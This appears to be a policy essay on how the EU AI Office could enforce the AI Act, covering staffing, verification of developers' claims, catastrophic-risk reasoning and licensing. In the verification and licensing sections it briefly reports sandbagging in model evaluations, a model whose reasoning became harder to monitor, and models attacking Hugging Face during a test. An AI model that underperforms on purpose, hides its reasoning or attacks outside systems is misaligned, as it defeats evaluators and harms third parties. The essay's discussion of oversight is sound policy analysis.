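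A supervisor may need provisional orders to enforce duties that depend on what a model can do. The Garante temporarily banned ChatGPT's processing ten days after the fault that prompted its investigation. An authority that moves this fast has to act on little evidence, and if it is wrong, it takes a useful product away from millions of people.

### One authority, and courts that have yet to rule

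The AI Office does not have to wait for a lead country. *From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, 2025) describes how long that can take. Shortly before the GDPR took effect in May 2018, Meta changed its terms to treat personalised advertising as part of its contract with users. The Irish DPC was at first inclined to accept this. Other authorities objected, and the EDPB overruled the DPC, which fined Meta €390 million in January 2023.

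Such a dispute cannot arise over general-purpose models, because the Commission alone decides. A company also cannot end an investigation by opening a subsidiary in another member state, and it challenges a Commission fine directly in the EU's courts. Zhou expects the old problems to return for most other AI systems, which national authorities will supervise. 高 reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact, although the deadline was in August 2025.

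Courts can rule only on the cases that reach them. Individuals such as Nowak and Schrems, and associations such as Mousse, started many of the important data protection cases. The AI Act, unlike the GDPR, gives people no right to compensation, so most early cases will probably be appeals by companies against the Commission. Some members of the European Parliament have proposed adding liability rules, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

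The Commission can also help by issuing formal decisions in some cases, even when a company offers to change its conduct. Formal decisions take longer, and a court may annul them, but the DPC's informal agreements with Meta and X produced no judgment that another regulator could cite.

### Thirty-six people

Stan reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, days before the office gained its enforcement powers. The table compares this with other enforcers, using figures from the CNIL, the Irish Examiner's *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission* (2026), The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission sought €10m budget increase to beef up staff numbers* (2025) and Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

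| Enforcer | Staff | Whom it supervises |
|---|---|---|
| CNIL | 303 | Controllers in France, including 109,249 organisations with a data protection officer |
| Irish DPC | 295 | Controllers in Ireland, including the European headquarters of several of the largest technology companies |
| European Commission, Digital Services Act | 270 | The largest online platforms and search engines |
| AI Office, all units | More than 140 | Providers of general-purpose models, along with much other work on AI |
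| AI Office, evaluation unit | 36 | Mainly the 5 to 15 developers of models with systemic risk |

The evaluation unit has 36 staff, about an eighth as many as the French or Irish authority, but it oversees far fewer companies. It has between two and seven people for each developer, while the CNIL has one post for every 360 organisations with a data protection officer. A quarter of the DPC's staff deal directly with complaints, and the AI Office does not yet receive as many.

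The harder problem is finding people who can test these models. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (2025) reported that the office had €46.5 million in funding, while the UK's AI Security Institute started with £100 million. It also found that at least two of the office's employees had moved to the institute that year. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has called for at least 200 people in the safety and compliance units alone. Eight think tanks asked in September 2026 for 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that 38 more people would join the AI Office to monitor companies.

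Borrowing staff is quicker than recruiting them. In July, the EDPB (2026) supported this for data protection when it discussed how authorities could make resources available to the one leading a case. The EU's cybersecurity agency already helps the Commission. However, lending staff disrupts the lender's own work, and the borrowed experts eventually return to it.

### Checking what developers declare

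Even with more staff, a regulator would need a way to check what companies send it. Uuk reports that the signatories of the November 2026 open letter to the European Council asked for the means to verify developers' claims about computing use and evaluation results. The AI Act presumes models to be risky based on their computing use, which nobody can measure from outside the data centre. According to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), such checks could also cover claims about safety tests, protective measures and the uses of a released system, without exposing the developer's secrets.

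Outside evaluators can usually only send a model questions and read its answers. After early tests of OpenAI's o3, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, warned that it could not rule out "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs below its ability (cited in Future of Life Institute, 2026). An evaluator who sees only wrong answers cannot tell whether the model is unable to do a task or is deliberately failing it. Access to the model's internal reasoning would help evaluators tell the difference.

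The AI Office is better placed to get access to models than the UK institute, which has more experience but no legal power to insist on it. Anthropic did not let the institute test its Mythos 5.1 model before release, according to Martino Lena. The Commission can demand access to a model, including its source code.

Inspectors could also work on site. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers, and Anthropic's chief executive has committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. The International Atomic Energy Agency has long checked declarations with seals, cameras and visits to nuclear sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors discovered that Iraq had pursued an undeclared weapons programme, and the agency later gained wider rights to look for such activity. An AI Office that checked only the declared tests and training runs could be misled in the same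 way. But resident inspectors may grow too close to the company, and any copy of a model they take away is one more that could be stolen.

Even perfect access leaves some questions open. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway because the company relied mainly on the model's good behaviour. An inspector could confirm all of this and still have to decide whether the release was acceptable.

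### When one failure is too many

Data protection law developed in response to failures. The CJEU's judgments on Digi and the Bulgarian revenue agency both came after hackers had accessed people's data. Those affected could claim compensation, and other organisations could avoid the same mistake. But if an AI model helped someone release a deadly virus, the regulator would learn where the limit should have been only after many people had died.

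This argument holds even if a catastrophe is unlikely. Suppose ten developers each release four models a year, and each release independently carries a one in a thousand risk of catastrophe. Over ten years, the 400 releases would carry a 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 33 per cent, chance of at least one catastrophe. Experience would give little warning, since there would be a 67 per cent chance that nothing happened and the developers looked safe. It would take about 3,000 releases without a catastrophe, or 75 years at this rate, to be 95 per cent confident that the risk per release was below one in a thousand.

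The figures are invented, but the reasoning is sound for dangerous capabilities and their safeguards. It is much weaker for most duties that an inspector can check by comparing documents and dates. If a company reports late or rewrites a criterion after seeing the results, the AI Office can correct the problem and clarify the rule for the next company.

One reply to the argument is that a regulator can learn from near misses, because serious accidents often follow smaller ones, as at OpenAI. The Code of Practice sets no deadline for reporting near misses, but aviation shows how such reporting can work. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and air traffic controllers about their own mistakes, and the aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation that someone has reported. The drawbacks are that some rule-breakers escape punishment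 and officials have to read a great many reports to find the few that matter. Reporting also can't help when there is no near miss to report, and somebody who quietly uses a model to design a pathogen may give no warning.

Another reply is to set limits before the first accident. Signatories of the Code already have to set their own, and in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). A government that sets a limit without past cases to guide it may block a harmless model or let through a dangerous one. Wolff and colleagues feared that alarm over ChatGPT would lead to hasty rules that raise costs without reducing the risks. For a catastrophic risk, a limit that is somewhat too strict is probably better than one that is too loose, provided that somebody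 has the job of revising it.

Licensing goes furthest, because nobody may release a model until the regulator approves it. Nuclear power is regulated this way, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission took almost four years, from 2008 to 2012, to license two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Even a six-month review would delay an AI model for longer than OpenAI now takes to replace one, and the cost of applying would burden small companies most. Governments could reduce the delays and costs by licensing only models above a set level of capability.

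A licence is also only as reliable as the examination behind it. The American aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. An AI regulator with too few testers would depend on developers in the same way. It would also have to decide at what stage to require a licence. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a licence required only at release would have come too late.
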